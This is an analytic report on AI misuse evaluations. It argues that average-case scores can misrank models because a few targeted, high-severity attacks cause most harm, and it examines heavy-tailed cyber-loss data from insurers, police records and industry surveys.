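# Measuring AI misuse when a few targeted attacks cause most of the harm

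## What do misuse evaluations measure?

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI system would help someone cause deliberate harm, such as breaking into a company's network, defrauding its staff or growing a pathogen. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviewed more than 200 recorded incidents and classed them as misuse only if the system's user meant harm and its developer did not. This definition includes state-sponsored hackers using OpenAI's ChatGPT for phishing (sending fraudulent messages that pose as trustworthy ones), but excludes apps that exist to make fake nude images of real people, because their developers share the user's purpose.

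Developers run most of these tests before they release a model, and the results can affect the release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counted twelve developers that had published safety policies for their most advanced models by April 2026. Nearly all of those policies set thresholds for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a model that crosses one gets extra safeguards or a restricted release. Developers therefore use test scores in place of a judgment about harm.

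Misuse evaluations usually report an average, such as the share of harmful requests a model answers or the mean gain in its users' success. These average-case metrics give every test item equal weight, regardless of how much harm would follow from it. If a few attacks cause most of the harm, equal weights can rank models in the wrong order.

### Four kinds of test

The cheapest tests are refusal and compliance benchmarks. An evaluator sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, often wrapped in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass the model's safety training), and a person or another model labels each reply as a refusal or compliance. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. A request for a generic scam letter counts as much as a request for a plan to rob a particular bank. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FUSE* that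 these scores alone understate risk, because a model may refuse most queries and still give usable instructions on the few it answers.

In expert grading, specialists judge the quality of a model's outputs. Google, for example, had specialists judge whether two of its Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about CBRN weapons. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) describe this exercise in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* and object that the experts only assess the answers and never work with the model. The experts can spot a wrong step in a procedure, but they cannot tell whether an attacker would have noticed it too. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, so they do not show what anyone could do with it. The *International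 AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, also warns that red teams with limited access or resources often miss faults, so finding no risk does not show that the risk is low.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, regardless of whether it is willing to do it. They range from multiple-choice questions to exercises in which the model acts as an agent and must use software tools to carry out a hacking task over many steps. Zhang describes a test of 322 questions that virologists with doctorates wrote to assess practical knowledge of virology lab work. The usual score is the share of items solved. According to Jin and colleagues, this score alone overstates risk because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that capability scores also leave out the operational side of an attack and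 its impact.

Human uplift studies put people back in. Uplift is the gain in a person's success from using an AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. In the standard design, researchers give one group access to the model and let a control group use the ordinary internet, then compare how the two groups do. Vaccaro and colleagues propose reporting the ratio

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

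so that U = 5 means a fivefold gain. Where nobody in the control group can do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as a flag that the model has turned an incapable person into a threat.

Researchers use "uplift" both for any change in human performance and for dangerous changes only. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the system, outcome, population and comparison each time the word is used. The comparison can be unreliable if the control group also uses AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that members of the control group may encounter AI in a search engine or use a chatbot after hours.

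Whether AI seems to help novices can depend on which outcome a study measures. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares two biology results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage task. Both are uplift studies, and a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of what the models could do for a novice.

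### Attempts, success and severity

What people care about in the end is harm, and the simplest way to write it down is as a product. For any one class of attack,

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity,

where severity is the size of the harm if an attack succeeds, in money, records or lives. Total harm is the sum over all classes:

$$H = \sum_i N_i \, p_i \, S_i$$

Cyber-risk analysts used this decomposition before anyone applied it to AI. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for quantifying such risks, derives risk from how often someone acts against an asset, how likely the act is to cause a loss, and how large the loss is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to AI-assisted hacking and split the attempts into the number of attackers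 and the attempts each makes in a year. They also named the ways AI could raise the total risk: more attacks ("volume uplift"), a better chance that each succeeds ("efficacy uplift"), and the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims ("target uplift"). Across their nine scenarios, no single factor drove the increase. That finding rests on estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

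Most of the evidence from the four kinds of test concerns the middle term, the chance of success:

- **Refusal benchmarks** bear on attempts and on success together, because a refusal leaves the would-be attacker to work unaided or give up. They measure neither. They contain no count of how many people would ask, and no record of what those people would do with an answer.
- **Expert grades and capability scores** are indirect evidence about the chance of success, usually for one stage of an attack.
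- **Uplift studies** measure a change in the chance of success directly, though on a safe substitute task and with recruited volunteers.

Evaluators mostly account for severity when they choose which areas to test, such as biology or hacking. Within a test, every item usually counts the same. One exception is *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the actions of AI agents by how much damage they do. It reports a defense that improved the headline number while making the worst outcomes worse.

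The number of attempts is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on who the attackers are, and developers are often vague about that. Zhang found one policy, from the company Magic, that specifies a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies use terms like "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

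### Targeted and volume attacks

A targeted attack is prepared for a particular person or organization, while a volume attack is sent to many recipients with little or no tailoring. In *Common cyber attacks* (2016), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) classes ordinary phishing as a volume attack and spear phishing, which uses a deceptive message tailored to its recipient, as a targeted one. It adds that preparing a targeted attack could take months.

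*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* defines a scalable attack as one whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, while a targeted attack takes effort for every victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people. To make up for that, a targeted attacker has to pick victims worth far more than average, which requires being able to tell who they are.

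Targeted and un-targeted attacks differ by degree, because an attacker can put more or less effort into each victim. An email that drops the recipient's name and employer into a template is slightly targeted. The NCSC observes that both kinds of attack pass through the same stages, and that attackers of every level tend to try off-the-shelf tools first. It also listed ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) among the un-targeted attacks, whereas Murray and colleagues, nine years later, treat it as a case in which attackers can choose richer victims. The boundary also depends on how much work tailoring takes. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), wide-scale attacks have stayed generic because customizing them took a lot of manual work, which a language model can reduce.

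### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, criminals launch 10,000 volume attacks in one period. These succeed 1% of the time and cost the victim $500 per success, so the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $500 = $50,000. In the same period, they launch ten targeted attacks, which succeed 2% of the time and cost the victim $5 million per success, so the expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × $5 million = $1 million. A new AI model then changes one of the two success rates.

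| | Expected successes | Average success rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100.2 | 1.001% | $1,050,000 |
| Volume attacks succeed 2% of the time | 200.2 | 2.000% | $1,100,000 |
| Targeted attacks succeed 3% of the time | 100.3 | 1.002% | $1,550,000 |

Doubling the success rate of the volume attacks adds $50,000 of harm and moves the average success rate from about 1% to 2%, which an evaluator would easily notice. Raising the success rate of the targeted attacks by one percentage point adds $500,000 of harm but moves the average by 0.001 percentage points, which is too little to notice. If the two changes came from different models, a ranking by average success rate would make the first model look worse, with an increase a thousand times as large, although the second adds ten times as much harm. The average counts every success equally, but here one targeted success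 causes as much harm as 10,000 volume successes.

The result depends on the severities. If a targeted success cost $500,000, the two models would add the same harm, and below that figure the average would rank them correctly. The example shows that an average can be badly misleading, but whether it is in practice depends on real losses.

### Three different tails

People who worry about relying on averages in AI safety often say the danger lies "in the tail", which can mean at least three things.

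Some misuse evaluations measure rare model outputs. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same prompt many thousands of times and give a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* studies these rare outputs. When people query models billions of times a day, even very rare outputs will occur, and a test that samples each prompt a few times will probably miss them.

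Most participants in an uplift study may gain little, while a rare participant with the right background and enough patience goes from failure to success. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore separate the worst-case uplift of determined attackers from the average gain of typical users. The think tank's report compares an attack to a ladder on which each attacker already has some rungs, such as money, equipment or expertise. A model that supplies one more rung may be useless to a novice but decisive for a group that lacked only that rung. For the same reason, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), from a team at Amazon, measures help with improving an existing plan separately from help with writing one from scratch.

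Another case is rare severe consequences, where the losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. The invented attacks above are an example. If they succeed or fail independently, all ten targeted attacks fail in about 82% of periods, and an observer of those periods would put the cost of crime at about $50,000. After the harmful model arrives, all ten still fail in about 74% of periods.

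A model's rarest outputs are not always the ones that lead to the largest losses. One model might produce a crude scam letter once in a million replies and cause only a trivial loss. Another might help anyone who asks with background research on a company's finance department, as a salesperson might want, and one user in many thousands might use that research to steal $20 million. Better sampling of the model's replies would not expose the second case, because the output is routine and only the user and the loss are rare.

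### Two factual premises

This report's argument against averages concerns severe consequences and depends on two facts. The first is that a small share of attacks causes most of the harm. If harm were spread more evenly, equal weights would distort the results little, and the usual scores would be good enough.

The second is that the costly attacks are mainly targeted. This does not follow from the first, because malicious software that spreads by itself can cause enormous losses without anyone choosing the victims, and a mass email can happen to reach someone who controls a large account. If a few untargeted attacks like these cause most of the losses, evaluators should still weight their scores by severity, but they would gain little from testing personalized attacks in particular. The NCSC says that a targeted attack is "often more damaging" but gives no figures. The economic argument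 gives a reason to expect targeted attackers to take more from each victim, but it also implies that targeted attacks are few, so only records of actual losses can show whether they cause more harm in total than untargeted ones.

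## How concentrated are the losses from cyberattacks?

In records kept by insurers, police forces and commercial data firms, a small share of cyber incidents accounts for a large part of the total losses. Researchers disagree about how large that part is. Some find that the largest losses are so extreme that the average loss has no stable value, while others find a long tail of large losses but a usable average.

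### The tail index

A common model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law, or power law. Under this law, the chance that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where x₀ is the smallest loss the law covers and α is the tail index. If α is 2, losses above $10 million are a hundred times rarer than losses above $1 million. If α is 1, they are only ten times rarer, so the losses between $10 million and $100 million add up to as much as those between $1 million and $10 million. Below 1, each tenfold step up in size adds more to the total than the step before it.

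The index also fixes how much of the total the largest losses hold. The top fraction q of losses starts at x₀q^(−1/α). When α is above 1, the average of all Pareto losses above a given level is α/(α − 1) times that level. The top fraction therefore contributes q × x₀q^(−1/α) × α/(α − 1) to the overall mean, and the overall mean is x₀ × α/(α − 1). Dividing the contribution by the mean gives

$$\text{share of the top fraction } q = q^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}$$

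| Tail index α | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.24 | 64% | 41% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% |

When α is near 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the estimated share of the total that comes from the largest losses. If α is 1.1 but an analyst estimates 1.24, they will calculate that the top 1% of losses make up 41% of the total instead of 66%.

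When the index is 1 or below, the formula no longer applies because the mean is infinite. Any real list of losses still has an average, but that average tends to rise as the list grows, because eventually an incident occurs that is much larger than any before it. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an index of 0.7 for the number of personal records lost per breach. At that index, total losses grow in proportion to t^(1/0.7), where t is time, so doubling the period multiplies the number of lost records by about 2.7. A test score based on the mean loss would be just as unstable.

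The main alternative to the Pareto law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution. A lognormal can also have a very long tail, but the tail eventually thins faster than any power law, so the mean is always finite. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms. The largest fraction q of losses makes up a share Φ(σ − z) of the total, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. For σ = 2, the largest 1% of losses make up about 37% of the total.

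### What insurers paid

Insurance claims are a good source of data on dollar losses because insurers have to work out what they owe. For Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), an industry group called CyberAcuView supplied 69,683 US claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Of these, 38,181 have a recorded loss, and the main distribution of losses uses 24,873. Verizon added the deductible back to each insured loss to approximate the full cost.

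Half of those 24,873 claims cost more than $83,000, 10% cost more than $920,000, and 2.5% cost more than $5 million. Verizon did not publish the mean but says it has seven digits, so it is at least $1 million. That is above the 90th percentile, which means more than 90% of claims cost less than the mean.

The mean also lets us calculate the minimum share of losses that comes from the largest claims. The smaller half of the claims cost at most $83,000 each and the next 40% at most $920,000 each, so together they add at most 0.5 × $83,000 + 0.4 × $920,000, or about $410,000, to the mean of about $1 million. The largest tenth of claims must therefore account for at least $590,000 of the mean, or 59% of all losses. Their true share is almost certainly higher, since most claims cost well under the maximum for their group.

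Verizon's percentiles also give a rough idea of the tail's shape. A lognormal that passes through the median and the 90th percentile has a σ of about 1.9. It predicts about $3.3 million at the 97.5th percentile and a mean of about $480,000, both well short of what Verizon found. A Pareto law through the 90th and 97.5th percentiles does better at the top. Between those two points the share of claims that cost more falls by a factor of 4 while the loss rises by a factor of about 5.4, so

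$$\alpha \approx \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 5.43} \approx 0.8$$

Taken literally, an α of 0.8 implies an infinite mean. This estimate is only illustrative, because it rests on three rounded points. If the 97.5th percentile were $3.7 million instead of $5 million, α would be 1. A lognormal with a larger σ, about 2.5, would also have a slope of 0.8 over this range and then fall more steeply beyond it. The calculation shows that the tail is heavier than the middle of the distribution suggests, but not which distribution the tail follows.

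The most extreme claims come from the software supply chain, where malicious code or a crippling bug in one company's product harms its customers. Verizon counted 600 of these claims, with a median of $252,666. The top 2.5%, about fifteen claims, each exceeded $100 million and together were worth at least $1.5 billion. The smaller half of all 24,873 claims, more than 12,000 of them, adds up to at most about $1.03 billion. The $100 million figures are the limits of the victims' policies, and the real losses were higher. Because the category includes bugs, some of these losses did not come from attacks.

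About 0.7% of all claims in the dataset reached the policy limit, which Verizon considers too few to affect its analysis much. That is reasonable for the median, but if most of those claims are among the largest 2.5%, then roughly a quarter of that group shows the policy limit instead of the full loss. Large companies also stack several policies on top of one another, and a claim on one policy doesn't show what the policies above it paid. Verizon also left out claims that paid nothing, usually because the loss was below the deductible. Including them would add thousands of small losses, which would raise the top tenth's share of the total.

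Losses are concentrated partly because victims differ in size. The median loss was about $38,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million and about $283,000 for those above $250 million. But losses are also concentrated within each group. Among the large companies, the top 2.5% of claims exceeded $22 million, nearly 80 times the group's median. Among the small ones, the same cutoff was about $1 million, or 26 times the median. The small companies' worst 2.5% of claims, however, cost them over 7% of annual revenue, compared with no more than 2% for larger firms. An evaluator who measures severity in dollars will therefore give little weight to some attacks that could ruin a small business.

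### Power law or lognormal?

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated tail indices from three databases. Advisen collects incidents from court records, regulators and the news. SAS OpRisk lists operational losses above $100,000, of which they used only the cyber incidents. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse lists data breaches by the number of records exposed. Their preferred estimator gave indices from 0.54 to 1.18 for financial losses and from 0.38 to 0.82 for records exposed, and they concluded that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases.

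Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, using complaints that victims filed with the French Gendarmerie. Of 208,037 complaints between July 2015 and April 2019, 60,985 reported a loss above zero. Their model combines the rival distributions, with a lognormal for smaller losses and a Pareto tail above about €10,000. The tail index is 1.24, which implies a finite mean, and they treat a finite mean as a necessary condition for insuring the risk. The losses are still lopsided. The median was €522 and the mean €3,477, and a single complaint for €8.07 million made up nearly 4% of the total.

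The losses in the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, fit a lognormal distribution fairly well. For incidents between 2015 and 2024, the median loss was $603,000, the 95th percentile $32 million and the mean $14 million, all in 2024 dollars. A lognormal with the same median and 95th percentile would have a mean of about $11 million, not far below the actual mean. Cyentia doesn't name a distribution or estimate a tail index, but it plots the losses on a logarithmic scale, where a lognormal would form a symmetrical bell. The plotted curve departs from that shape with a "shoulder" of small losses, mainly from accidental disclosures.

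Cyentia relies mainly on the Zywave database, formerly called Advisen. Eling and colleagues found an infinite mean in an earlier version of the same data, so the choice of source can't fully explain the disagreement.

| Study | Measure of loss | Losses used to fit the tail | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Records per breach | Not stated in the abstract | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Eling and colleagues, Advisen | Dollars, malicious incidents | 87 | 0.90 (0.63 to 1.17) |
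| Eling and colleagues, SAS | Dollars, malicious incidents | 67 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.29) |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Euros, police complaints | Top 3.4% of 60,985 | 1.24 (1.21 to 1.26) |

One reason for the disagreement is that the cost of a breach rises more slowly than the number of records exposed. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) reviewed estimates of this relationship. One analysis of moderate breaches found that cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, and another that included larger breaches found a power of only 0.3. If cost grows as records to the power k, a tail index of α for records becomes α/k for money. Maillart and Sornette's 0.7 for records would then become 0.92 under the first estimate of k or 2.3 under the second, so the same breaches could have an infinite mean in records but a finite one in dollars.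 This conversion ignores the scatter in costs, which varied about fivefold among moderate breaches of the same size. It also leaves out attacks that cause damage by stopping work instead of exposing data.

The samples of the largest incidents are also small. Eling and colleagues had thousands of incidents, but only the largest few dozen or few hundred are informative about the tail, and the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. For records that organizations exposed through negligence, one rule for choosing the threshold kept 2,055 incidents and gave an index of 0.38, while another kept 27 and gave 0.74. For money lost to malicious incidents, all four of their preferred estimates are below 1, but the confidence intervals all include 1. The French result is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. When Dacorogna and colleagues applied the Hill estimator, a standard alternative,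 to the same tail, they got an index of about 1.04, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.82. Neither study rules out the other's conclusion about money.

With so few large events, the two laws can be impossible to tell apart. Wheatley and colleagues fitted several curves to US hacking breaches since 2014, using between 47 and 167 events depending on the threshold. A plain Pareto law gave an index of about 0.35, which is far below 1, and the mean is infinite at any index of 1 or less. But a lognormal law and a Pareto law with a maximum both fitted better, and equally well. A maximum is realistic because nobody can steal more records than exist, and it makes the mean finite. Financial losses also have a maximum, because no company can lose an infinite amount. The practical question is whether the average stabilises within the number of incidents that anyone will ever observe.

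The data will also make large losses look too common if expensive incidents are more likely to become public. Advisen has a dollar figure for only 2,476 of its 53,317 malicious incidents, under 5%. Eling and colleagues tested for this bias by comparing incidents from the six months before and after US states began to require companies to report breaches. They found no consistent change in the size of the losses or of the victims. This is some reassurance, but the test covers only breaches of personal data, and few of those incidents have known losses. A comparison from Cyentia is more worrying. Incidents from 2024 that the firm Feedly gathered largely from media coverage had a median loss of $28.5 million, thirty times the $950,000 median for that year in Cyentia's main database.

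The French complaints have almost the opposite bias. Most came from individuals, who have less to lose than a company, and the Gendarmerie doesn't cover the big cities. About 70% of the complaints left the loss blank or put it at zero. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest amounts by hand and found that the most common mistake was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. In a heavy-tailed dataset, a few such errors, if uncorrected, can change the estimate of how concentrated the losses are.

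The dispute matters a lot to an insurer that has to price the worst possible year, but less to evaluators deciding whether they can treat all successful attacks alike, because losses are highly concentrated under every candidate distribution. The lognormal fitted to Cyentia's figures attributes about 54% of losses to the top 1% of incidents. The lognormal fitted to Verizon's median and 90th percentile still attributes about a third to them, even though its upper tail is too thin. Under the French tail index, the largest 1% of losses above €10,000 make up 41% of the total from all losses above that level.

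However, Wheatley and colleagues estimate that moderate breaches, those of up to 100,000 records, cost the US more in total than larger ones, at about $42 billion a year compared with about $10 billion. The estimate is rough. For moderate breaches, it multiplies a survey's rate of breaches by an assumed average of 10,000 records and $150 per record, but it prices large breaches at only $5 per record. Even so, the large breaches would account for about a fifth of the cost while making up well under 1% of the incidents. In this case, a test that ignored moderate breaches would miss most of the harm, and one that counted every breach equally would badly underrate the large ones.

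All these records describe incidents that did some damage, and they omit almost all failed attempts. Misuse evaluations mostly score attempts. Since most attempts cause no loss, losses must be more concentrated across attempts than any of these figures indicate.

### Are the largest losses growing?

Cyentia's trend model estimates that the median loss rose fifteenfold after inflation, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. The 90th percentile rose less than fivefold, from $6.0 million to $28.5 million. It was therefore about 32 times the median in 2008 but only about ten times the median in 2024. If these estimates are right, losses have become larger but less concentrated. However, the model's 2024 median looks high, since it is three times the $950,000 median that Cyentia reports elsewhere for incidents that year.

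Verizon's claims don't show the same narrowing. Across 7,348 claims from 2019 and 2024, the median rose by about 80% between the two years, to roughly $110,000, while the 90th and 97.5th percentiles slightly more than doubled, to about $1.05 million and $5.14 million. Consumer prices rose by about 23% in that time. The 2024 figures may still change, because lawsuits can add to a claim for years. Eling and colleagues, whose data end around 2020, found no significant change in the severity of malicious incidents but exponential growth in their number. In terms of the harm equation, they attribute the growing threat to N, the number of attacks, rather than S.

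These overall trends hide large differences between kinds of incident. According to the Cyentia Institute, the median ransomware loss rose twentyfold between 2008 and 2024, to $3.2 million, and the 90th percentile rose from $5.0 million to $27.6 million. For other intrusions into computer systems, the median doubled to $1.3 million, but the 90th percentile fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. Part of that fall may be because Cyentia gives each incident a single label, so an intrusion that ends in ransomware may count only as ransomware. Wheatley and colleagues found that hacks were getting worse when measured in records, as the tail index fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Anyone who weights test results by severity would have to update the weights regularly. Weights based on Cyentia's 2008 figures would now overstate losses from the costliest intrusions by a factor of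 thirty and understate losses from the costliest ransomware attacks by a factor of more than five.

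## Are the costliest attacks the targeted ones?

Loss records seldom show whether the costliest attacks are targeted, because they rarely include how the attacker chose the victim. *2023 spear-phishing trends* (2023), a report by Barracuda, a company that sells email security, states that spear phishing makes up less than 0.1% of emails but causes 66% of breaches. This statistic is often cited, but it is misleading as evidence that the costliest attacks are targeted.

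### Where the 66% comes from

The two halves of the statistic come from different sources. For the first, Barracuda analyzed 50 billion emails across 3.5 million mailboxes and classed nearly 30 million of them, or 0.06%, as spear phishing. For the second, a market research firm surveyed 1,350 IT and security staff for Barracuda in December 2022. In that survey, 75% of respondents said their organization had suffered a successful email attack in the past year, and 50% said it had fallen victim to spear phishing. Barracuda divided 50 by 75 and presented the result as a share of breaches.

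The figure is a share of organizations, because the survey counted each organization once, however many attacks it had suffered. Suppose that, of 100 organizations, 75 had suffered a successful email attack and 50 of those had fallen for spear phishing. If the 50 each suffered one spear-phishing attack, and all 75 also suffered nine attacks of other kinds, spear phishing caused 50 of 725 successful attacks, or 7%. If the 50 each suffered ten spear-phishing attacks and nothing else, and the other 25 each suffered one ordinary attack, the share is 500 of 525, or 95%. The survey answers would be identical in both cases. The questions also covered only email attacks, so even a count of attacks would not give spear phishing's share of all breaches.

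The 0.1% figure is also ambiguous. On its summary page, Barracuda gives it as a share of all emails, but in the full report it also calls it a share of "email-based attacks". Most emails are harmless, so the two shares would be very different. Barracuda puts spam and malware at about 16% of emails. If those count as attacks, spear phishing is nearly 0.4% of attacks, almost four times the stated figure.

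Barracuda describes spear phishing as highly personalized, but most of the emails it put in this class are volume attacks, which a criminal can send to thousands of people unchanged. Scams make up 47% of the class, with hooks such as lottery winnings and unclaimed packages. Another 42% impersonate well-known brands such as Microsoft and DHL, and 3% are extortion, mostly threats to release embarrassing videos that the sender claims to have.

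Only two of Barracuda's attack types clearly require effort aimed at a particular victim. In business email compromise (8% of the total), a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or sensitive data. In conversation hijacking (0.3%), the criminal uses information from a compromised account to join or imitate a real business exchange. Together they come to about 2.5 million emails, or one in 20,000. The survey doesn't show how many breaches they caused.

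Barracuda also asked organizations what their most expensive email attack had cost. The average was $1.1 million for those that had fallen for spear phishing, compared with about $761,000 for victims of other email attacks. That 45% gap is modest for attacks that supposedly cause most of the damage. The most expensive attack also may not have been the spear-phishing one. Smaller organizations reported spear phishing less often, so part of the gap may reflect the size of the victims.

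### One insurer's losses

Insurance claims data avoid the survey's counting problem because they record the financial loss from each incident. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers claims to a cyber insurer whose clients average about $2 billion in annual revenue. In the first half of 2026, extortion, driven by ransomware, made up 5.8% of claims and 73% of losses. Those shares imply that the average extortion claim cost about 44 times as much as the average of all other claims. These averages include the many claims that cost the insurer nothing.

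Resilience also traced 85.3% of losses to a person who fell for a fraudulent message, call or request, up from 17.7% in the first half of 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported this as the share of losses that began with spear phishing, but Resilience's broader category combines phishing, social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) and transfer fraud (tricking them into sending money). It includes generic lures such as fake software updates and password-reset emails, so spear phishing's share could be far below 85%.

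Since 73% and 85.3% add up to 158%, at least 58% of all losses must have come from extortion that began with deception. Deception therefore mattered a great deal in the most costly class of attack, but these figures don't show whether the attackers prepared it for a specific victim.

The apparent surge since 2024 in deception's share of losses mostly reflects a drop in the share caused by incidents at clients' vendors. Vendor incidents caused 81.5% of losses in the first half of 2024, when ransomware attacks hit Change Healthcare, which processes US medical claims, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. By the first half of 2026, they caused 2.3%. If vendor incidents are excluded, deception's share fell from 96% in the first half of 2024 to 49% in the second half, then recovered to 87% by the first half of 2026.

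Percentages like these can change sharply because they depend on few claims. Only 3.4% of claims in the first half of 2026 had produced a loss, or roughly 1.6 losses per 100 policies, and the amounts will grow as claims mature. The percentages also depend on the category chosen. Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows ‘New Economics’ of Cybercrime* (2026) attributes 50% of 2025 losses to phishing, while Resilience's broader category accounts for 47% in the first half of that year and 75% in the second.

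### How attackers get in

A much larger set of incidents gives a different ranking. Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, *2026 DBIR* (2026), identifies how attackers first got in for about 20,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. They exploited a software vulnerability in 31% of cases, used phishing in 16% and stolen credentials in 13%. A further 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a situation to talk the victim into helping, often by phone.

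The figure for credentials was 22% a year earlier, but part of the fall is because Verizon started to track pretexting separately. Without that change, the new figure would be 16%. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) ranks valid accounts, such as those with compromised passwords, as the top entry technique in every year since 2016, at 43% to 60% of incidents. The ranking of entry routes evidently depends on the source and on which stage of the attack it counts.

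Phishing and pretexting together started 22% of the breaches Verizon counted. In Resilience's portfolio, deception accounted for almost the same share of claims, 21.7%, but 85.3% of losses. Software vulnerabilities, the most common starting point in Verizon's count, caused 7% of the losses in Resilience's portfolio. The comparison is loose because the two groups of victims differ, but it shows how much a ranking by number of incidents can differ from a ranking by money lost.

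The entry route doesn't show whether an attack was targeted. One attacker scans the internet for devices with a known flaw and breaks into any they find, while another spends months looking for a flaw in a single company's systems. Verizon would record both as exploited vulnerabilities. The same goes for passwords, which criminals can buy in bulk or steal from one chosen administrator.

Some evidence suggests that the bulk supply of stolen access matters for ransomware. Resilience cites a Verizon finding that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a password leak or an infection with an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, in the year before the attack. This is consistent with gangs attacking whichever organizations they can buy access to. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group, since many organizations that never suffered ransomware must have had leaks too.

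### Tailoring after the break-in

Ransomware gangs pick many of their victims, and perhaps most, opportunistically, according to Computer Weekly's account of *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a white paper by Britain's NCSC and National Crime Agency. Once inside, the gangs work out the quickest route to a payment. They encrypt a company's systems if it cannot operate without them, but may only threaten to publish the data of a health or social care provider, for which privacy matters most.

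The gangs also appear to look up what a victim can afford before setting the ransom. In earlier breach data, Verizon found that the median opening demand was about 1.3% of the victim's annual revenue. A typical ransomware attack therefore begins as a volume attack and becomes targeted partway through, so ransomware, the largest source of loss in Resilience's claims, doesn't fit neatly into either category.

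Another insurance analysis compares attacks by whose systems the attackers entered, which doesn't show whether targeted attacks cost more. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the broker Willis analyzed 5,500 cyber claims. Direct attacks, meaning those on an organization's own systems, made up 58% of ransomware notifications and 95% of the costs. Attacks through vendors made up the other 42% of notifications and 5% of the costs. A direct attack therefore cost about 14 times as much, on average, as one through a vendor. But a direct attack could come from a gang that happened to find an unpatched server or from one that had studied the company for months.

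A targeted attack can also harm organizations other than its target. *Half Of This Year's Manufacturing Ransomware Came From Groups That Did Not* (Hinton, 2026) describes the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production at three British plants for more than five weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organizations, most of them small and medium-sized suppliers. However the attackers found Jaguar Land Rover, they could harm its suppliers without selecting them.

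### Targeted fraud is often cheap

Business email compromise is the best test among common crimes of whether targeted attacks cost more, because the criminal has to know who pays whom. In the insurance claims that Verizon analyzed, the median loss from these attacks was in the mid-$50,000s, below the $83,000 median for all claims. The value of the invoice limits what a criminal can steal at once, and victims who act quickly sometimes get money back. A few losses reached $10 million, but most were far smaller.

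Business email compromise is also common. Together with transfer fraud, it accounted for 58% of the incidents observed by the insurer Coalition, according to Insurance Business' *Willis finds cyber coverage adequate for most breaches and first-party losses*. This complicates the economic argument that a targeted attacker must look for exceptionally valuable victims. An ordinary company is valuable enough when the attacker only needs to read an email thread and change a bank account number.

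The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) receives complaints from individuals as well as companies. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts reported losses for 2025 at $20.9 billion. IC3 attributes $3 billion of that, about 14%, to business email compromise. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, or 41%, across 72,984 complaints, an average of roughly $118,000 each.

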